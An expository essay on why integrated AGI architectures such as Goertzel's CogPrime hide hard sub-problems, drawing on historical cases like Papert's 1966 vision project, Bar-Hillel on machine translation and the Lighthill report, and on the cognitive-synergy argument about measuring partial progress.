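# Hidden hard sub-problems in integrated AGI designs: why they arise, how they upset schedules, and how builders plan for them

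## What integrated AGI designs are, and the risk their builders accept

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Closely related terms include "strong AI" and "human-level AI". Pei Wang recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream AI researchers did not widely share the outlook behind the term, so the minority who did started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI as a program that can choose the best action toward its goal in any environment and set itself sub-goals along the way. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a less demanding definition in *CogPrime* (2012), an overview of his own design: "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, using limited resources". The limit on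 resources matters because there is already a known mathematical recipe for general intelligence with unlimited computing power. The difficulty is achieving it on computers that exist.

A cognitive architecture specifies the fixed mechanisms that a mind uses. An integrated cognitive architecture joins separate components for memory, reasoning, learning, perception and action into one system that its builders intend to be generally intelligent. Several older architectures shaped later designs. Soar, the subject of a 2012 book by John Laird, runs on production rules, if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of a working memory. ACT-R, which John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built mainly to model human psychology, also uses production rules to select its actions. LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group, models working memory and a repeating cycle of perceiving,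 attending and acting. *The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (Wigmore, Goertzel and Iklé, 2012) merged LIDA's diagram with several others into one picture of a human-like mind.

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built differently. Their developers train a very large neural network on text, images and code, and any division of labour between remembering and reasoning forms inside the network during training. Developers also attach search tools and outside memory to such networks. Unlike them, the builders of an integrated architecture must specify in advance how, for example, a logic component will hand a half-finished inference to a learning component, and any such specification may contain a hidden research problem.

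### CogPrime and its parts

CogPrime is Goertzel's integrated design. OpenCog, an open-source software framework, implements part of it. The full account fills two volumes, the second of which is *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014).

Much of the design turns on one formula, which Goertzel calls the cognitive schematic:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

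A CogPrime schematic gives the estimated probability that the system will reach a goal if it carries out a procedure in a given context. For example, a virtual dog's goal is to please its owner, and the context is a stick on the ground and an owner saying "fetch". The dog has to learn the missing procedure. A production rule in Soar or ACT-R has a similar form, but a CogPrime schematic always has an uncertain truth value and may have one or two of its terms blank. Most of CogPrime's components exist to fill in the blanks or estimate the probability.

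The AtomSpace is the shared memory that nearly every other component acts on. It is a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms, and a link can join more than two nodes or point to another link. For example, the fact that cats eat mice is stored as a link between the predicate "eat" and the ordered pair (cat, mouse). Each Atom has a truth value (a probability and a weight for the evidence behind it) and an attention value (its current and long-term importance). Other components store percepts, parsed sentences, learned procedures and conclusions in the AtomSpace and retrieve the Atoms they need.

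Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the reasoning component, takes uncertain statements from the AtomSpace and returns new statements with estimates of how far to trust them. Goertzel gives the example of a robot in a preschool predicting whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN lists the pairs of inference rule and stored fact that could yield an answer, rates each pair's chance of success by analogy with past inferences, and repeats the procedure on the promising ones. If no pair looks promising, PLN is stuck, and the system calls another component.

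Often that component is MOSES, which learns programs. Given a measure of success, such as how well a program separates past regulars from everyone else, it returns a short program that scores well. To find one, it evolves a population of candidates, uses a probabilistic model to guess which variations are worth trying, and penalises length. In Bob's case, MOSES might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. If Bob is wearing a tuxedo, PLN can extend the rule to him, since a tuxedo is also formal dress. The builders call this kind of help between components cognitive synergy, and *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, proposes it as a possible foundation for AGI.

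A sizable network contains far more Atoms than a computer can process at once, so Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) sets priorities among them. It uses a record of which Atoms the other components have used and which Atoms helped to reach a goal, and it assigns importance values by passing an artificial currency from Atom to Atom. Short-term importance determines how much processor time an Atom gets, and long-term importance determines whether it stays in memory.

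Perception was the least settled part. Goertzel doubted that PLN and MOSES could handle raw sensor data in real time, so he proposed attaching a separate deep-learning system, with DeSTIN as the candidate. DeSTIN would find patterns at rising levels of abstraction in camera images and similar data, and links would connect those patterns to Atoms. It could also hold low-level motor skills, so that a MOSES program might issue the command "pick up the cup" and leave the finger movements to DeSTIN. By 2012 the team had connected OpenCog to a small humanoid robot, the Nao, but Goertzel described the connection as extremely simplistic. He wrote that building the proper hybrid was "just" a matter of software engineering, but warned in the same sentence that testing it might bring many surprises.

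The designers' favourite example of how these parts would work together begins with a teacher telling the system, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." Language processing turns the sentence into Atoms. The built-in goal of pleasing the teacher receives a large share of ECAN's currency and produces a sub-goal of making a structure that is both new and appealing. PLN uses past experience to choose actions, such as trying a few structures in an internal simulation before touching a real block. It also predicts that something tall and thin will probably fall over. After a failed attempt, the Atoms for that structure lose short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance to be recalled later. Records of past activity show that newly formed concepts tend to surprise people, so the concept-forming processes get more currency. They produce many useless concepts,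 but also a blend of "car" and "man". MOSES, or a simpler search method, works out a procedure for making an arm. The teacher calls the result beautiful and asks what it is. The system works out what "it" refers to and answers that it is a car man. The praise increases the importance of the Atoms and processes that helped.

All of this is a thought experiment. The closest the team had come to running such a system was a virtual dog, in 2007 and 2008, that learned tricks by imitation and reinforcement and responded to simple commands. Goertzel did not claim that it was nearly as intelligent as a real dog. However, he believed that a system able to do the blocks task in the intended, general way would already have every basic component and interaction that an adult-level mind needs. If so, the child's task contains most of the difficulty of the whole project.

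### What Goertzel conceded in 2010

In October 2010, after finishing the last chapter of the book about CogPrime, Goertzel explained on his blog why he believed in the design and where he might be wrong. He admitted that building a working system would still require solving several research problems, each about the size of a PhD thesis. He thought that by this point in his career he had a decent intuition for telling "tractable PhD-thesis-level research problems from intractable conundrums". He also thought the parts were very likely to work vaguely as expected, and that if they all did, the whole should reach human-level AGI.

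This statement is candid and quite precise about the risk, which rests on two claims. The first is that the whole design will work if its parts work, and the second is that the parts will work. For the unsolved parts, the second claim is supported partly by existing computer science and partly by one man's judgment of which problems will prove solvable. He had been refining the design since about 1996, so his judgment had some basis. Still, he did not list the problems in the post, so an outsider could not check how he had classified them.

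Goertzel, Ke and colleagues (2013), in *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, describe their case as a qualitative argument, not a proof. The 2012 overview says that mathematics cannot yet analyse systems of this complexity, and that the team had not implemented and tested enough of CogPrime to provide convincing evidence. Yet it ends by saying that human-level AGI needs "not a new scientific breakthrough, nor a miracle", but only some years of sustained work by a moderate-sized team. Holding both views requires assuming that nothing in the untested part will need a breakthrough.

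A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses the dangers of AI, went further than Goertzel. In a thread titled *What are your contrarian views?*, the commenter argued that researchers had already worked out the components (planning algorithms, logic engines, pattern extractors, evolutionary search), that implementable designs existed for combining them, and that no "significant known unknowns" were left. When somebody asked why the AI didn't exist yet, the commenter replied that all the pieces of bitcoin were available in 1999, but bitcoin still took ten years to appear.

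The bitcoin comparison shows that known pieces can go unassembled for a decade, but it cannot show that the known pieces of AGI are sufficient. We know that bitcoin's pieces were sufficient only because someone built it. The claim is also weaker than it first appears, because it covers only known unknowns, which are questions somebody has already noticed. A hidden sub-problem is by definition one that nobody has noticed or that everyone has underestimated. Another comment on the forum, equally friendly to CogPrime, asked only that people implement the architecture and solve the "unknown unknowns which pop up along the way", which assumes that those problems will be solvable.

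### Three ways for a problem to be intractable

Goertzel's word "intractable" can mean that a problem needs too much computation, that nobody knows how to solve it, or that solving it would require full AGI. Each kind of problem needs a different response.

The clearest case of too much computation is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Hutter's reduced version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Rathi reports that its computation time is *t* · 2^*l*, so each extra bit doubles the time. A 100-bit program is about as long as a twelve-letter word and could describe almost nothing about the world around a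 person. Yet with *l* at 100 bits and *t* at a single step, AIXItl would still need about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, which would take a machine performing 10^18 steps a second some 40,000 years.

CogPrime has milder cases of the same problem. MOSES has to search a set of possible programs that grows very steeply with program length, and chains of inference in PLN branch at every step. Goertzel calls both problems obvious. He relied on each component to help prune the other's search, and by 2012 he had seen that work only in simple cases.

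A problem can also stay unsolved because nobody has the idea it needs, and then faster machines don't help. Later in October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel discussed whether anyone could build an AGI with a proof of its safety. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might allow such a proof, though it would waste far too much computation to be practical. Even with enough computation, the proof would show only that the system keeps to some mathematically precise goal, and he wrote that we do not know how to reduce the everyday notion of safety to such a goal.

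The third kind is a problem as hard as AGI itself, informally called AI-complete. An example appears in Goertzel's discussion of how to measure progress toward a machine that can earn a degree from an online university. He rejects passing half of the courses as a halfway mark, because a machine that could do that would almost surely be very close to the final goal. A plan that includes such a task as an intermediate step is circular, because the step cannot be finished until nearly everything else is.

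Better hardware or a good approximation may get a project past the first kind of problem. The second kind requires a new idea, and nobody can schedule when it will come. The third requires a different plan. Builders can sometimes avoid a hard problem. Children seem to be born with biases that let them learn language, and Goertzel acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what these biases are or how they work. He planned instead to give the system a ready-made language parser and let it improve the parser through experience. If that improvement worked, the project could do without a theory of how children learn language.

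### When the design needs every part

CogPrime's main components depend on one another, so when one fails, others that have nothing wrong with them work less well. This makes a failure more damaging than it would be among rival methods for the same job, where only the failed method is lost. MOSES helps PLN when inference is stuck, PLN helps MOSES draw lessons from earlier searches, and ECAN directs the search in both. Without MOSES, the system in the blocks task loses its means of learning to build an arm, and some of the inferences that relied on MOSES for pruning also explode. Goertzel says that without this mutual help the mechanisms would succumb to combinatorial explosions. The components can still be useful separately, and MOSES had already found commercial use in genetics and financial prediction, but such tools were not the project's goal.

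Goertzel answered that not every idea in the design had to be right. If CogPrime fell short, he expected the results along the way to suggest changes, and he considered OpenCog flexible enough to accommodate them. This argument has some merit. The design needs some component to fill each role, and the overview usually presents its chosen algorithm as "one good realization" of that role. DeSTIN was one of several candidates for perception, and the team had alternatives to MOSES in mind. An intractable sub-problem therefore stops the whole design only if it is inherent in the role or if no substitute exists for the failed component.

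For the reasoning component, the second condition was close to holding. Goertzel wrote that he knew of no other fully developed logic that could do PLN's job. The LessWrong commenter, though confident in the design, considered PLN a critical mistake and would have replaced it with a different form of probabilistic reasoning. In the architecture this was supposed to be a simple change, but the commenter conceded that OpenCog's existing logic engine was too tightly coupled to the rest of the system, and that the software probably needed a rewrite anyway.

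## Why a very hard problem can look like a modest one

Goertzel's confidence in CogPrime depended on his ability to tell a thesis-sized problem from an intractable one before anyone had solved either. Capable researchers have made such judgments since the 1950s, and some of their worst mistakes are documented. These mistakes have recognisable causes, and each cause has many chances to operate in an integrated design, whose builders have to judge so many unsolved problems at once.

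### Tasks that people do without effort

In July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed that summer workers in the artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) build "a significant part of a visual system". Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the group, chose vision partly because it seemed to divide well into sub-problems that each worker could take on independently. He expected the combined programs to be a landmark in pattern recognition.

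The system was to take a picture from an electronic camera, separate likely objects from likely background, describe the shape and surface of each region, and name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones. By the end of July it was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face, against a plain background. In August the workers would extend it to objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Papert split the programming into ten parts and assigned people to each. Sussman would write the program to find connected regions with "constant" surface properties, and Lamport the one to record which parts of the picture the system had investigated. Three people shared object identification and the program that controlled the others.

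Papert had some grounds for optimism. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, recalls in a 2018 essay on the history of AI that Larry Roberts, in his 1963 MIT thesis, had recovered all the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. That result persuaded researchers that perception was solvable in principle. Few had any experience to the contrary, since getting a picture into a computer in the early 1960s meant taking a photograph, making a print, and rotating the print on a drum past a single light sensor.

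Light falls off across the face of an ordinary brick, or a shadow crosses it, so brightness can change sharply within the brick and hardly at all where the brick ends. Careful lighting removes much of this problem. Papert's plan also included ratios between readings taken through different colour filters, which stay fairly steady when the light dims. These ratios don't help with the cigarette pack, where the sharpest colour boundaries are the printing. A program needs a model of what a pack looks like to discount the printing, and models of objects came in the last part of the plan. Papert noticed part of this difficulty, writing that separating objects from background was "really inseparable in practice" from describing the regions, but he kept the ten-part division.

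The group was still working on vision years later. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, gave a detailed account of vision research that ran into February 1970. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* still had a section on "The Vision Project". In a later *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, they argued that there was little merit in treating perception as separate from other kinds of thought and knowledge, which undercuts the idea that vision is a self-contained job. By 2018, according to Brooks, thousands of researchers had worked on computer vision for decades, and one of the field's half-dozen major journals alone had published 2,080 articles. The kind of image recognition Papert wanted by the end of August came only with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Mitchell (2021), in *Why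 AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates the rise of deep learning to around 2010.

Papert promised only part of a visual system, and his goal for July was narrow. But he misjudged the plan for August, treating the move from plain bricks to printed packs and cups as another month of the same work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec generalised from such cases. Mitchell quotes him as saying that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

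Moravec's explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain have evolved over about a billion years, so they do an enormous amount of work without our noticing. Project planners tend to list the steps they are aware of, and they aren't aware of any when they recognise a cup. Lack of computing power made things worse. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes machines running a million instructions a second, on which a single image filled the memory and serious analysis took hours.

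Some researchers have stated this illusion as a principle. Mitchell cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to recognise one's mother. She finds the same assumption in a 2016 remark by Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, that if a person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Goertzel was more careful and planned a separate perception system, but he too expected connecting it to be "just" software engineering.

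### A small step that needs everything else

In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that a good translator of novels needs, among other things, knowledge of the author's background and some creative ability. Meeting those requirements is obviously a hard problem. But in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he described an obstacle to machine translation in a story simple enough for a small child.

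Bar-Hillel discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and every competent reader picks the enclosure. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

He first considered the most natural method, which Warren Weaver had suggested in a 1949 memorandum that helped to start research on machine translation. Weaver proposed looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word to settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that the surrounding words settle the meaning only for an intelligent reader, who already has the relevant knowledge. Suppose a program connects "pen" with the nearby word "inkstand" and chooses the writing tool. It will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but the same rule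 will make it mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen." In John's story, a reader rules out the writing tool because toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. No dictionary or program of the time supplied that fact.

A programmer could add that fact, but the next sentence would depend on a different one, and so on, until the machine needed what Bar-Hillel called a universal encyclopedia. Even that would not be enough, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and a machine would have to do the same, but nobody had made a serious proposal for how. So choosing between two senses of one word, which Bar-Hillel considered only a preliminary to translation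 proper, requires general knowledge and common-sense inference.

His argument gives good reason to think that stored facts are not enough, and that no adequate method of inference existed in 1960. It does not establish the claim about every imaginable program, which would require a reason why nobody could ever find such a method.

His more modest practical advice was that researchers should build systems with a human editor in mind. He was willing to assume that such sentences are rare in some scientific texts, but as long as they occur at all, professional-quality output needs an editor. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey to which he attached the argument, has a section on partly mechanised translation as a commercial prospect for the near future.

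Bar-Hillel also explained why his colleagues thought they were nearly done. By his count, a twenty-word Russian sentence might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four (he thought five or six was more realistic), only 3^4 = 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 percent of them, so the remaining work looks minor. But the available methods could not settle those last four words. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy": the last 20 percent takes many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent may stay out of reach.

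Researchers later described problems like Bar-Hillel's as AI-complete, meaning as hard as AGI itself. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which has an exact definition. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete. AI-completeness has no agreed exact definition and no comparable method of proof, so calling a problem AI-complete is a conjecture about its difficulty.

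CogPrime's blocks task contains a similar step, in which the system has to work out what the teacher means by "it". The account of the task covers this step in half a sentence. A ready-made parser can identify "it" as a pronoun, but choosing among the tower, the arm and the whole figure may require knowledge of the situation and of what teachers usually ask about. The builders did not overlook this need for knowledge, since CogPrime, unlike the translation programs of 1960, has a general memory and a reasoning component to draw on. But they could not finish the language component until the reasoning component worked on everyday situations, so the language component was poorly suited to a self-contained thesis.

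### Methods that succeed on small cases

Suppose a program has to choose among 10 options at each step of a plan. With 5 steps there are 10^5, or 100,000, possible plans, and with 20 steps there are 10^20. This growth is called a combinatorial explosion. A computer that checks a million plans a second would take a tenth of a second to check all the 5-step plans and about 3.2 million years to check all the 20-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

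Builders try to control the explosion by pruning, which means discarding unpromising options before searching further. Small differences in the quality of pruning have very large effects on long plans:

| Options left at each step | Time for all 5-step plans | Time for all 20-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 3.2 million years |
| 5 | 0.003 seconds | 3 years |
| 3 | under 0.001 seconds | 58 minutes |
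| 2 | under 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

On a 5-step plan, every version of the program seems instantaneous, so a successful demonstration on short plans is almost no evidence that the pruning is good enough for long ones. Goertzel had seen CogPrime's components prune each other's searches only in simple cases, where good and mediocre pruning look alike.

James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, gave the best-known statement of the problem when he reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science in Britain. He found that AI techniques worked in small problem domains but did not scale up to realistic ones. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Lighthill report*, the running time of general-purpose methods quickly became impractical, so programs needed detailed rules of thumb specific to each problem. Lighthill's examples of failure included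 robots meant to combine hand-eye coordination with common sense, which he found entirely disappointing, and chess programs, which played no better than human amateurs. He expected researchers to abandon this kind of work within 25 years. Mitchell reports that Lighthill's review and an equally negative American one led to sharp cuts in funding.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill described his survey of the field as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in his review that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers. A reader's comment on Brooks's essay quotes McCarthy as saying in a 1973 debate on the report that general-purpose robots were in even worse shape than Lighthill thought. But McCarthy denied that the combinatorial explosion was to blame. Programs for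 common-sense reasoning had used relatively little computer time, and he thought they failed because nobody had worked out how to describe the everyday world in a formal language.

If Lighthill was right, better pruning or faster machines might eventually make a failing project work. If McCarthy was right, they would only produce the same failures sooner, because the program has no way to represent the facts it needs. A builder who sees a component fail on realistic cases may not be able to tell at first which diagnosis applies.

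The later history of chess suggests that Lighthill gave too much weight to the combinatorial explosion. In 1991 Moravec reported that two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the top 100 players in the world. The number of possible games had not shrunk since 1973, but designers had built faster machines and found better ways to decide which positions to examine.

A mathematical proof that a problem is hard requires similar care, because most such proofs concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete then, on the widely held assumption that no fast method exists for the whole class, every exact method will take impractically long on some inputs as the inputs grow. That is a good reason not to promise an exact answer to every question, but the inputs a system meets in practice may be easier, and a good approximation may still be possible. For example, satisfiability,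 the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is NP-complete, and a formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* combinations of values. Engineers who check chip designs nonetheless routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure that a solver can exploit. So a worst-case result about logical inference would not show that PLN, CogPrime's reasoning component, must fail. Its builders would have to measure how running time grows on the inferences their system needs.

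### Names that stand in for mechanisms

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a critique of his own field. Among other things, he criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he gives the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says the researcher is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He advises calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding.

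The same trick works on stored knowledge. An essay on the website Read the Sequences repeats McDermott's example of a network in which a link records that happiness is a state of mind. This looks like a piece of psychology because a human reader supplies the meaning of the words. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the link records only that happiness is a G1073, which is all a program can use under either name.

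McDermott's second complaint applies directly to large designs. Ireson-Paine, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, highlights his description of a researcher who identifies the shortcomings of a program's first version and then acts as if that were the same as writing the second. This habit discourages other people from working on the problem, because it appears solved on paper. McDermott admitted to these faults himself, so inexperience cannot fully explain them.

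In *Dreams of AI Design* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, extended the criticism to whole architectures drawn as boxes with meaningful labels and arrows between them. When we read a label such as "contemplative", he argues, we predict what the box will do by imagining ourselves being contemplative. We then credit the diagram with a prediction that came from our own brain, whose workings we cannot see.

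His contrasting example is chess. Someone could explain that a program should make good moves, that good moves are those likely to win, and that moves likely to win are those that follow a prudent strategy, and still be no closer to writing the program. The minimax search tree replaces this circular explanation with a procedure. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. A machine can carry out each of these steps without first understanding what "good" means. Yudkowsky recommends asking AGI designers what their system does and why they expect it to work, without letting them point to humans as an example.

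Much of CogPrime passes this test. If we rename PLN and MOSES, its program-learning component, we can still examine their inference rules and search procedure. The blocks story is weaker because a renamed version would have to specify how the system picks the blend of "car" and "man" out of its many useless concepts before a teacher has praised it, and this choice is most of what makes the episode look creative. "Cognitive synergy" is also partly a label, since it describes the result that the builders want from the connections between components. Goertzel gave mechanisms for some of these connections, but it was still unknown whether they achieve that result at full scale.

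The renaming test is good at exposing a sub-problem that nobody has started on, but it is much less reliable at predicting whether an approach will work, because a mechanism can be clear and still fail or obscure and still succeed. Yudkowsky's examples of empty designs included a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain", whose builders are shocked when nothing much happens. Large neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, although their developers cannot fully explain how the systems arrive at their answers.

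### Hard problems that gave way

Experts have also overestimated how hard a problem is. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation, even of scientific material, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. Mitchell (2021) listed translation between hundreds of languages, along with chess and Go, among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines.

Nobody had written the universal encyclopedia. Newer translation systems are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text. Facts about the sizes of boxes and playpens influence which words people write together, so a network can pick up many of their effects without anyone entering the facts. This approach is closer to Weaver's N surrounding words than to anything Bar-Hillel considered feasible. He was right that the surrounding words alone are not enough, but he did not foresee that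 a machine could get the missing knowledge from millions of other texts.

Mitchell's own list of hard problems also became outdated quickly. In 2021 she placed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, alongside making sense of what we see and walking along a crowded sidewalk. By 2026 open-ended conversation had become the ordinary way to use a commercial language model, and the leading models could usually resolve ambiguities like the one in John's story. The original sentence is now a poor test because it has been reprinted for more than sixty years and was probably in the models' training data. Experts have misjudged methods as well as tasks. In a reply to a reader of his 2018 essay, Brooks recalled that researchers had all decided that backpropagation, the procedure used to train today's networks, was a dead end, and he acknowledged that they were wrong.

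How much these successes prove is debatable. Mitchell warns that a network can score well on a test by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without having the ability the test is named for. If translation had been AI-complete, good machine translation would mean that AGI had already arrived. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must hold either that machine translation still falls short of Bar-Hillel's standard, which was professional quality with no human editor, or that translation never required general intelligence. I find it hard to rule out the second possibility.

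 A problem can seem to need the whole of intelligence because the only solution anyone can imagine goes through the whole of intelligence.

This kind of surprise is less useful to the builders of an integrated design than it sounds, because one underestimated sub-problem can stop the whole system even if another proves easier than expected. A sub-problem's solution may also not fit the design. Image recognition was solved by networks that learn to name the object in a picture in a single course of training, and these have no separate place for most of Papert's ten programs. A team that had spent the intervening decades perfecting the region finder would have seen its component discarded when the problem was solved.

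## Why testing the parts says little about the whole

Engineers normally test the parts of a machine before assembling it. A pump that fails on the bench will fail in the engine, and one that works on the bench probably won't cause trouble later. In an integrated AGI design, both inferences are doubtful. A component that depends on others may look weak alone, and one that runs well alone may produce nothing the others can use. Goertzel and his colleagues worked out this position in some detail. If they are right, a builder can't expect to learn early whether a sub-problem is intractable.

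### The argument from trickiness

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, observed that researchers can name goals whose achievement would indicate human-level AGI, such as passing university on the same terms as a human student, but can't agree on what would show that a system is halfway there. One proposed measure of partial progress is the coffee test, associated with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee. Others are answering questions about a story, passing the elementary-school reading curriculum, and learning an unfamiliar video game from experience. For each test, some researchers think it captures the core of the AGI problem, while others suspect that a special-purpose program could pass it without being any closer to general intelligence.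 In 2011 the only way to settle such a dispute was to have many people try hard for a long time.

Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty was inherent in general intelligence. They call a property of a whole system tricky if a seemingly minor change in how the system is built can make the property disappear. They hypothesize that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited, and that much of the trickiness comes from cognitive synergy.

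They imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten is as capable as a person. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. The numbers are illustrative, since no theorist has such a list, and another design might need seven components and be badly impaired with five. In either case, capability stays close to nothing for most of the project and climbs steeply near the end.

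Synergy of this kind explains why a half-built system performs badly, but an easy enough test might still detect what little it can do. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore added a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, some system is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better. They suggest this might be true because a component meant to work with many others may be harder to build than one meant to work alone. It may also have to be more complicated, since it must deal with the rest of the system as well as its own problems. In their experience with OpenCog, preparing an algorithm for tight integration usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run by itself.

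If the assumption holds, a special-purpose program will beat the partly built AGI on any proposed test, and losing to it doesn't show that the design is wrong. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They wrote that two thirds of an AGI system may not be much use, just as two thirds of a human brain may not be. They acknowledged that they had proved nothing and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of partial progress.

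The comparison with the brain supports their argument less than they thought. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, wrote in the comments that damage to one small area can cause a rare symptom such as confabulation (sincerely reporting false memories), while damage to any of several areas can impair working memory. He took this as support for synergy, and it is for complex abilities such as planning. But people with such injuries often lose particular abilities and keep many others, which psychologists can measure. Their decline is much less steep than the one in the ten-component illustration.

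Another reader, Josh Jordan, suggested the Hutter Prize as a test that nobody could cheat. The prize rewards programs that compress a large sample of Wikipedia text into fewer bytes. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors, that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and that there might be nothing feasible in between. He was largely right about the prize, whose strict limits on memory and running time have favoured refined compressors. However, compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well, and large language models learn by predicting text. As developers trained models that predicted text better, the models also improved at translating, answering questions and writing programs, long before anyone could say they matched people at everything. This counts against the broader claim that general intelligence, however one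 builds it, allows no useful intermediate measure, though it doesn't refute the argument for CogPrime, which has a very different structure.

### What it means for one process to help another

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to define synergy precisely enough to measure. He considers a system with goals, a record of its past states, and several cognitive processes, such as logical inference and evolutionary program learning. Each process chooses its next step by searching the record for patterns that have led to progress on the goals. A process is stuck when it finds no step that is likely, with good confidence, to take the system to a significantly better state.

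Stuckness is a matter of degree. For each pattern *P* that a process might bring about, Goertzel multiplies four quantities: how well the system tends to achieve its goals when *P* is present (*g*), the confidence in that estimate (*c*₁), the probability that the process will bring *P* about with the resources it has (*e*), and the confidence in that probability (*c*₂). The largest product gives the process's confidence that it knows how to proceed:

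confidence = max over *P* of (*g* × *c*₁ × *e* × *c*₂)

stuckness = 1 − confidence

Suppose the best pattern available to PLN, the reasoning component, has the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.18, so PLN's stuckness is 0.82, and its computing time might be better used by another process.

Two processes have cognitive synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Separate tests cannot detect this. Suppose that PLN and MOSES, the component that learns programs, each get stuck in 40 out of 100 situations. If they get stuck in the same 40, joining them gains nothing. If the two sets of 40 don't overlap, at least one component is always unstuck and can help the other, so the pair may get through all 100. Each component, tested separately, scores 60 in both cases.

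Testing components in pairs is more informative, but it can miss effects that depend on three components working together. Goertzel extends the definition to three processes that together leave the system stuck much less often than any two of them would. A system with ten components has 45 pairs to test and 120 groups of three.

A free process can help a stuck one only if it can use the other's unfinished work. PLN works with statements and MOSES with programs, so somebody has to provide a translation in each direction. Goertzel treats this as a question of cost. In his example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and is about to conclude that Bob is helpful. It can take this step by inference alone. Or it can translate "Bob is nice" into a form that the evolutionary learner uses, let the learner find the next conclusion, and translate the answer back. He conjectures that when two processes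 *A* and *B* have synergy, the detour is often much cheaper:

cost(translating from *A* to *B*) + cost(the step in *B*) + cost(translating back) ≪ cost(the step in *A*)

If direct inference takes 1,000 units of computation, the learner's step takes 100 and each of the two translations takes 20, then using the learner takes only 140 units. If each translation takes 600, using the learner takes 1,300 units, more than direct inference, although neither component has become any worse.

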